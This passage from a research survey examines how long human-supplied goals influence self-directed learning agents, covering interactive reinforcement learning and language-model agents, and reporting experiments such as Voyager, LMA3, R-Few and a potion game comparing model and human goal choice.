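A similar problem arises in interactive reinforcement learning, where an adviser tells the agent what to do in a particular situation. According to *Persistent Rule-based Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2021), the methods of the time used each piece of advice once and discarded it, possibly because wrong advice would do more damage if the agent kept it. Agents that stored the advice needed significantly fewer interactions with the adviser and learned at least as fast, provided the advice was accurate enough. The advisers were probably programs, since the results compare levels of accuracy.

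To limit the damage from wrong advice, these agents choose between following stored advice, following their own policy and exploring. *Broad-Persistent Advising in Interactive Reinforcement Learning via Latent State Encoding* (2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which the agent gradually relies less on old advice and more on what it has learned. Human influence fades here too, but by the designers' choice rather than because the agent has found more things to do.

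An agent that stores advice for exact situations can reuse it only when the same situation recurs, which is rare outside simple environments. Advice in the form of general rules needs fewer interactions but takes the adviser more time and thought. An agent can pursue a goal such as "fill the cup" from any starting point, so a single goal from a person can remain useful in situations that the person never saw.

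### Testing whether the influence lasts

A proper test would withdraw the person and let the agent continue learning. It would have four steps:

1. Train some agents with a person's help and others, under the same conditions, without any.
2. Withdraw the person at an episode chosen in advance, whether or not they have finished teaching. Let some of the helped agents keep stored suggestions and any reserved quota, and remove these from the others.
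3. Keep training all the agents until their repertoires have grown several times over.
4. At regular intervals, measure how often each agent succeeds at the person's goals, how often it chooses them, and how many other goals it has learned.

Training must continue after the person leaves, because an agent whose policy no longer changes cannot forget anything. The comparison with unhelped agents is just as important. Suppose the helped agents succeed 90% of the time when the person leaves and the unhelped ones 40%, and the gap later shrinks to five percentage points. The helped agents may have fallen to 45% because they forgot what they learned, or the unhelped ones may have risen to 85%, in which case the help only let agents learn sooner.

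A third group could receive the same number of randomly chosen goals, to show whether the person's choices mattered or any extra goals would have worked as well. This comparison is worth making because large numbers of randomly chosen outside goals helped a robot arm learn to lift an object in Akakzia's test.

The test would also need many runs, because the basic kitchen agent's score on the hard goals had a standard deviation of 47.5 points. By the standard formula, detecting a 20-point difference between two groups with 80% power would take about 90 runs per group, though a less variable agent or environment would need fewer. Teodorescu and colleagues used ten.

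Of the experiments described so far, Help Me Explore comes closest to this test. Its partner program stopped once it had nothing left to suggest, and the agent still finished far ahead of agents that had never had help. But the experiment doesn't show what happens if a person leaves halfway through the teaching, and its agent was able to keep practicing the suggested goals it had failed to reach.

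The partner left later when it took part in fewer episodes, so the effect of when the help ended can't be separated from the effect of how much help there was. Akakzia and colleagues published their code and trained agents, and adding a fixed cut-off for the help would probably be a small change.

IMAGINE had a clearer withdrawal of help in one test, where its partner program left after the first 10% of episodes. The agent did well, which is evidence that the effects of early help can last. It could not be compared with an agent that got no help, though, because IMAGINE starts without goals and gets its first ones from the partner.

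In *Action Advising with Advice Imitation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), a program that had already learned a game advised a student on its actions at every step until a fixed advice budget ran out. The student then played on alone. One version of the student learned to imitate the advice and kept reusing it afterwards. The student had a single task, so the experiment doesn't show whether an agent with many goals would keep choosing the ones a person gave it. The robot Leonardo was tested on what it could still do after its sessions with human teachers, but not after a further period of learning alone.

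The person may also change during the teaching. Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues (2026), in *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems*, argue that studies of people and agents learning together should measure both sides, including whether the person's knowledge and skills last after the assistance ends. For an autotelic agent, it would be useful to measure whether a teacher who returns after a long absence can still tell what the agent can do. By then the agent may have thousands of goals the teacher has never seen, and the teacher would have to find out which are good starting points for the next suggestion.

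## Human goals in agents built on language models

In many recent agents, a large language model, a neural network trained to predict text, takes the place of an explicit goal sampler. It reads a description of the situation and writes the agent's next task in words. A person can easily inject a goal by typing it. How long the goal influences the agent depends on where it is stored.

| Where the goal is kept | How it affects later tasks | What makes it disappear |
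|---|---|---|
| The current prompt | The model reads it when it writes the next task | The run ends or the context is reset; a standing instruction lasts until someone edits it |
| A memory file | The agent reads it back in later runs | The agent never writes it down, or someone deletes the note |
| A stored list of tasks | A program draws from the list and shows the model examples | Someone removes it, or the program stops drawing it |
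| The trained weights | Training on the task changes what the model can do and what it tends to propose | Later training on other tasks overwrites it |

### Goals in the prompt

*Voyager* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) used the language model GPT-4 to play the video game Minecraft. Before each task, GPT-4 received a description of the agent's surroundings and possessions, lists of the tasks it had completed and failed, and a standing instruction that began "My ultimate goal is to discover as many diverse things as possible". It then proposed a task and wrote a program to carry it out, revising the program if it failed. A second copy of GPT-4 checked the result. Programs that worked went into a library for later use.

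The instruction is itself a human goal, though a very broad one. GPT-4 received it each time it chose a task, so the instruction continued to influence those choices however many tasks the agent added. Voyager obtained 63 different items in 160 rounds of prompting, about 3.3 times as many as the other language-model agents in the comparison.

The researchers chose specific tasks only after this practice. They put the agent in a new world with nothing in its inventory and asked for a diamond pickaxe, a golden sword, a bucket of lava and a compass. It succeeded in all three attempts at each, taking an average of 18 to 21 rounds. Without the library of programs it had written for its own tasks, it succeeded in 11 of the 12 attempts but needed 26 to 36 rounds. The library therefore made the researchers' tasks quicker, though three attempts per task is very few.

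A follow-up, *VoyagerVision* (2025), set the first task by hand (collect one wooden log) and let the model choose the rest. The log stays in the history given to the model, but the agent has no particular reason to collect another.

Colas, Teodorescu and colleagues (2023), in *Augmenting Autotelic Agents with Large Language Models*, measured how much a few human examples in a prompt change an agent's goals. Their agent, LMA3, acts in CookingWorld, a text-based kitchen. The language model behind ChatGPT describes up to ten things the agent achieved in each episode, combines two to four known goals into a new one, and judges success. In IMAGINE, a partner program, a word-swapping rule and a learned classifier did these jobs, respectively.

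The prompt for describing achievements contained 11 example goals. One version of the agent had simple examples, such as roasting a white onion. In the other, which the researchers call the version with human advice, they replaced these with more elaborate ones, such as roasting an onion and a bell pepper and frying carrots, or checking whether there is something on the key holder. People wrote the examples in both versions, so the comparison shows the effect of the kind of example, not of having examples.

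With the elaborate examples, the agent discovered more varied goals, and the difference lasted for the rest of training. More of its goals combined several actions, and slightly more used general words such as "container". LMA3 collected about 9,000 distinct descriptions in 10,000 episodes. Because the 11 examples were in the prompt, they influenced the description of every episode. If they had been ordinary goals in a repertoire of that size, a uniform sampler would have given them about 0.1% of the practice.

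The advice made no difference on the researchers' 69 test goals. LMA3 scored 98% with it and 99% without it, averaged over five runs. The agents had sometimes achieved a goal without describing it, so the researchers used exact tests to search the stored action sequences for ones that achieved each goal. Both versions scored so close to 100% that the test couldn't have shown a benefit. Most of the 69 goals are also single actions on single objects, and the elaborate examples steer the agent away from describing goals like these. The hardest test goal was a recipe in the kitchen's cookbook, which two of the five runs with advice completed, compared with three of the five without.

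Some of the added variety may also be spurious. When people checked 100 attempts, they found that the language model had accepted 9% of the failures as successes and rejected 9% of the successes.

### Goals in a memory file

A standing instruction is usually the developer's. A user's goal normally arrives in conversation, and an agent that starts each run with an empty context loses it unless something writes it down. Nachkov, Wang and Van Gool (2025), in *LLM Agents Beyond Utility*, studied this with an agent built on Qwen3-4B, a small open language model. Each run has four steps:

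1. The agent reads what the user has typed, if anything.
2. It writes its own task, taking its memory file into account. It can keep the user's task, refine it, change it or replace it. If the user hasn't given one, it proposes a task itself.
3. It works on the task by alternating between reasoning, running code and reading the results.
4. It stores a summary of the run in the memory file. All other messages from the run are lost.

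This lets the agent turn down a person's suggestion, as Sigaud and colleagues had proposed for teachable agents. However, the study is purely qualitative, and the researchers don't report how often the agent changed or replaced a user's task.

The agent was reliable when the instructions were concrete and detailed. When asked, it solved a task described in one file and wrote the answer to another. It also identified which file contained its own prompt template, and it predicted the user's next question by finding the list of questions in its source code. With vague requests, it often gave up too early or explored too little. It could answer questions about the program in its folder, but didn't connect that program with itself.

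The agent also solved its self-chosen tasks very well, but the tasks were unimaginative. Left alone for several runs, it wrote a calculator, a password generator, a leap-year checker, a temperature converter and several programs that test for square or perfect numbers. Nachkov and colleagues note that such exercises are common in language models' training text. The agent explored its files only if the system prompt, the developer's standing instruction, encouraged it to, and then it often read the same ones repeatedly.

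The agent relied on its notes to carry information from one run to the next. Sometimes it didn't record that it had finished a task, or recorded the result without the task, and then it proposed the same task again. Its tasks were most varied when the prompt encouraged it to store the task, the action and the outcome together.

The researchers occasionally acted as users and asked for more novel tasks. The agent adjusted its choices in the next run, but it never wrote the feedback in its memory file, so the effect soon disappeared. This differs from the dilution described in the previous section because the agent had no record of the feedback to sample. Automatically copying every user message into the file would probably prevent this, though the researchers didn't try it. A larger model might also keep better notes.

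In *Is this machine playing?*, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) show how much written notes can influence an agent. They placed agents called Eko on a simulated island with blocks, a rock and a ring. In the main experiment, 13 agents ran on the language model Claude Opus 4.7 for 30 hours each. Every hour, the island was reset and the agent's context cleared, but the agent kept its files. The researchers gave the agents no task and did not intervene, but a file they had written described Eko as curious and easily bored.

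One agent drew a figure on the ground with blocks in each of 25 consecutive hours. At the start of each hour, it set its next goal by reading its list of earlier figures and choosing a figure that wasn't on it, such as an anchor or a sailboat.

The researchers then chose tasks for the agents. Agents with 30 hours of notes placed an average of 10.3 objects on the island's highest point within an hour, while agents with empty files placed 3.5. To test whether the notes were responsible, the researchers erased every mention of making extra blocks by throwing the rock hard from one agent's files. That agent then built an average of two five-block towers, down from six, and its scores on the other three tasks stayed the same.

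The agents rarely deleted their own notes, and false notes lasted as long as true ones. One agent had recorded that placing blocks was an unreliable way to stack them and that it should throw them instead. It built taller towers after the researchers deleted that note.

The researchers gave the agents goals only in these one-hour tests, after the 30 hours of free activity, so the experiment doesn't show whether an agent would write down a person's goal and return to it later, when choosing for itself. If an agent did, the person could read the note and correct or remove it, which is much harder with a goal learned into a network's weights. But the agent would have to pick out the note from everything else in its files, which grew roughly in proportion to the time it had spent on the island.

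### Human tasks in a stored list and in the weights

Some systems train the model itself on tasks it has written. In *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* (2025), a single model acts as both a challenger that writes tasks and a solver that answers them. The challenger is rewarded when the solver does badly, which pushes it towards harder tasks. In *Self-Challenging Language Model Agents* (2025), the challenger first tries out the tools in its environment, then writes a task and a program that checks success. These methods don't need tasks from people, but the tasks they generate may not be ones people care about.

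Yu, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision*, added a small number of human tasks to this kind of training. Their method, R-Few, keeps a fixed pool of human-labelled questions from a public dataset of 232,000. The pool contains either 1% of the dataset, about 2,300 questions, or 5%, about 11,600. Whenever the challenger writes a question, its prompt includes between zero and five random examples from the pool. The challenger's reward is

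$$r = 1 - 2\left|p - \tfrac{1}{2}\right| - \text{penalty for repetition}$$

where $p$ is the share of the solver's eight attempts that were correct. If four of the eight are correct, the challenger earns 1 before the penalty. If seven are correct, it earns 0.25, and if all eight are, it earns nothing. The paper also describes a reward for staying close to the human examples, but the printed formula doesn't include it, so the examples may influence the new questions only through the prompt.

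The solver then trains on the human and new questions that it answers correctly between 30% and 70% of the time. The method measures this rate again in each round, so a human question drops out of training once the solver has mostly mastered it but can return if the rate falls. The method also gives human questions more weight to prevent forgetting.

The pool works much like the reserved quota described in the previous section. If a prompt is equally likely to include any number of human examples from zero to five, five out of six prompts contain at least one, however many questions the challenger has written. But with 11,600 examples in the pool, each appears in only about 0.02% of prompts.

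The researchers compared R-Few with R-Zero, an earlier method that uses no human questions, and with General-Reasoner, which trains on the whole dataset. The scores are averages over nine tests of mathematics and general reasoning:

| Training | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.9 | 49.9 |
| R-Zero, no human questions | 48.2 | 53.7 |
| R-Few, 1% | 49.9 | 55.1 |
| R-Few, 5% | 50.7 | 56.7 |
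| SPICE, questions based on a collection of documents | 51.4 | 55.4 |
| General-Reasoner, all 232,000 questions | 54.3 | 56.0 |

On the larger model, R-Few with 5% of the questions did slightly better than General-Reasoner. It beat R-Zero on both models, but the human examples don't account for the whole gain, because R-Few also changed how the solver selects its questions. Without that change, its average on the mathematics tests fell from 71.0 to 69.1, compared with 67.6 for R-Zero. The experiment also doesn't separate the effects of using the human questions as examples for the challenger and as training material for the solver. SPICE, which uses documents in place of human questions, beat R-Few on the smaller model, so human questions are not the only way to guide such training.

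The clearest benefit of the few human examples in R-Few was more varied practice questions. A measure of variety in R-Zero's questions fell from 35 to below 20 in the first 50 training steps. It recovered later, but only because the questions became extremely long, and longer texts contain more different pairs of words. With R-Few, both variety and length stayed stable.

Yu and colleagues trained versions of the model, each with human questions from a single subject, and tested them on several subjects. Each version usually improved most in the subject of its questions, although mathematics questions helped in almost every subject. A person can therefore steer what the model becomes good at by choosing the examples, without writing the tasks it practises on.

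### Can the model's own proposals replace a person's?

Tasks written by a model can come close to human-proposed goals for learning how an environment works. In *Daedalus*, Edy, Conti and colleagues (2026) had one language model explore an environment and write tasks, and a smaller one attempt them. Tasks that were too easy or too hard went back for revision. When the smaller model failed, another component wrote advice based on the failure. The advice went into the agent's memory only if the smaller model then succeeded three times in a row with it. This check guards against false notes like the one that hampered the Eko agent.

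Edy and colleagues also ran the same method on training tasks that came with each benchmark, with the same number of tasks. The success rates on the benchmark's test tasks were:

| Benchmark | No memory | Memory from the model's own tasks | Memory from the benchmark's tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld (everyday apps) | 44.3% | 60.2% | 60.8% |
| τ²-bench (retail customer service) | 57.5% | 67.5% | 70.0% |
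| AutomationBench (business workflows) | 31.7% | 36.0% | 40.0% |

The model's own tasks produced about 96% as much gain as the benchmark's tasks on AppWorld, 80% on τ²-bench and 52% on AutomationBench. The last two figures are uncertain because the two kinds of memory differ by no more than about one and a half standard errors, and the researchers built only one memory of each kind per benchmark. The benchmark's training tasks also had an advantage because they came from the same source as the test tasks.

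In these experiments, people decided what counted as useful when they wrote the test, so the results don't show whether a model would choose the same things as a person. *Mind the Gap* (2025) compared tasks made up by people and by a language model. People more often proposed social activities and physical ones with everyday objects, while the model tended to propose abstract, mental tasks such as music and writing. The model's tasks nevertheless received higher ratings for fun and novelty, so a person judging them one at a time might not notice that fewer were physical or social.

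*Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026) studied choices that unfold over time, using an alchemy game in which each goal is to brew one of six potions. Four potions need two ingredients and two need four, in the right order. Some recipes contain clues to others. The player sees only whether the flask has filled.

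Each player first had to try making every potion twice. In each of the next 144 trials, the player chose a potion and tried to make it. A surprise test then covered the six potions and two new ones whose recipes a player could infer from the others. Data for the 175 human participants came from an earlier study. These participants received no extra pay or course credit for learning recipes, so any effort to learn all six was largely their own choice.

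The researchers ran a text version of the game 50 times with each of five models. Four were general-purpose: Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3 32B. The fifth, Centaur, is a model trained further on data from psychology experiments. They measured the variety of goals by entropy:

$$H = -\sum_{i=1}^{6} p_i \ln p_i$$

where $p_i$ is the share of the 144 choices that went to potion $i$. A player who chose every potion 24 times would score 1.79, the maximum, and one who never switched would score 0. A player who chose one potion 140 times and another four times would score 0.13.

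| Average | People | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Qwen3 32B | Centaur |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variety of goals (entropy) | 1.67 | 1.51 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.20 | 1.41 |
| Chose the same potion as last time | 54% | 53% | 93% | 93% | 94% | 35% |
| Chose a two-ingredient potion | 61% | 62% | 93% | 62% | 88% | 63% |
| Correct recipe while choosing freely | 40% | 70% | 87% | 7% | 68% | 26% |
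| Correct recipe in the surprise test | 64% | 99% | 22% | 16% | 19% | 17% |

GPT-5 and Qwen3 mostly found one easy recipe and kept repeating it. They succeeded far more often than people during free choice, but in the test they did about as well as a player who knew one recipe out of six. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was just as repetitive, but in every run it most often chose the first potion on the list, which it usually failed to make. Centaur switched more often than people did but learned little.

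People typically worked out the recipes one after another and then rehearsed them in turn. On average, each person tested ingredients in a systematic order about 13 times, compared with fewer than four times for any model. People also varied more in performance. Across all the measures, every model differed more from its most similar human player than people did from theirs.

Gemini 2.5 Pro was the exception on several measures. It repeated goals about as often as people did, had a similar preference for easy potions, and learned all six recipes almost perfectly. But its choices were less varied than people's, and its scores covered a narrower range.

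The researchers then tried to make the models behave more like people. In one version, the prompt told the model to act as a university student who was taking part for course credit and wanted to do their best. GPT-5's variety score fell from 0.12 to 0.08, and Qwen3's stayed at 0.20. Gemini's score barely changed, but the persona made its behavior less human on another measure. It cycled through all six potions in a fixed order about ten times per run, compared with 1.6 times without the persona and about two for people.

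When asked to reason step by step, GPT-5 became even more repetitive, scoring 0.04, while Qwen3's score rose from 0.20 to 0.73. Qwen3's improvement was bigger than the researchers' summary suggests, but its score was still far below people's.

The differences also persisted across several changes to the game. Replacing potions with acrobatic moves or made-up words hardly affected how the models chose goals, though Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded more often with the acrobatic moves. GPT-5.4, a newer model that can operate a web browser, played the same online version as the human participants and repeated its previous goal 84% of the time.

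In a second game, players filled nets with one kind of sea animal and lost their progress if they switched to another. People tend to stay with a goal too long. Claude Sonnet 4.5 switched in only 10 of 40 runs, GPT-5 stayed with a goal longer than people did, and Centaur gave up too early. Gemini and Qwen3 persisted about as much as people did, but the human data for this game were public, so Gemini may have seen them in training.

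### Limits of the potion game

Players chose their goals from six ready-made potions and could not invent their own. These goals are very different from the ones people give an agent at work or at home. The human participants were students in a psychology experiment, and their choices are not a standard for what an agent ought to practise. Molinaro and colleagues say that matching human choices isn't always desirable and that their findings need to be confirmed in realistic settings. Newer models might also behave differently, and GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning effort in the main experiment.

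The prompt matters too. The main prompt explained the rules but didn't ask the models to learn every recipe, while Voyager's prompt told GPT-4 before every task to look for variety. An agent with an instruction like that might well try all six potions. So the game measures what models do by default, which is most relevant to someone who lets a model choose its goals without saying what they want.

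The experiment also included no human suggestions during the 144 free choices, so the results don't show whether a single suggestion would have led GPT-5 to choose something other than its preferred recipe, or whether it would have gone back to that recipe afterwards. Molinaro and colleagues call for research on people and models choosing goals together.
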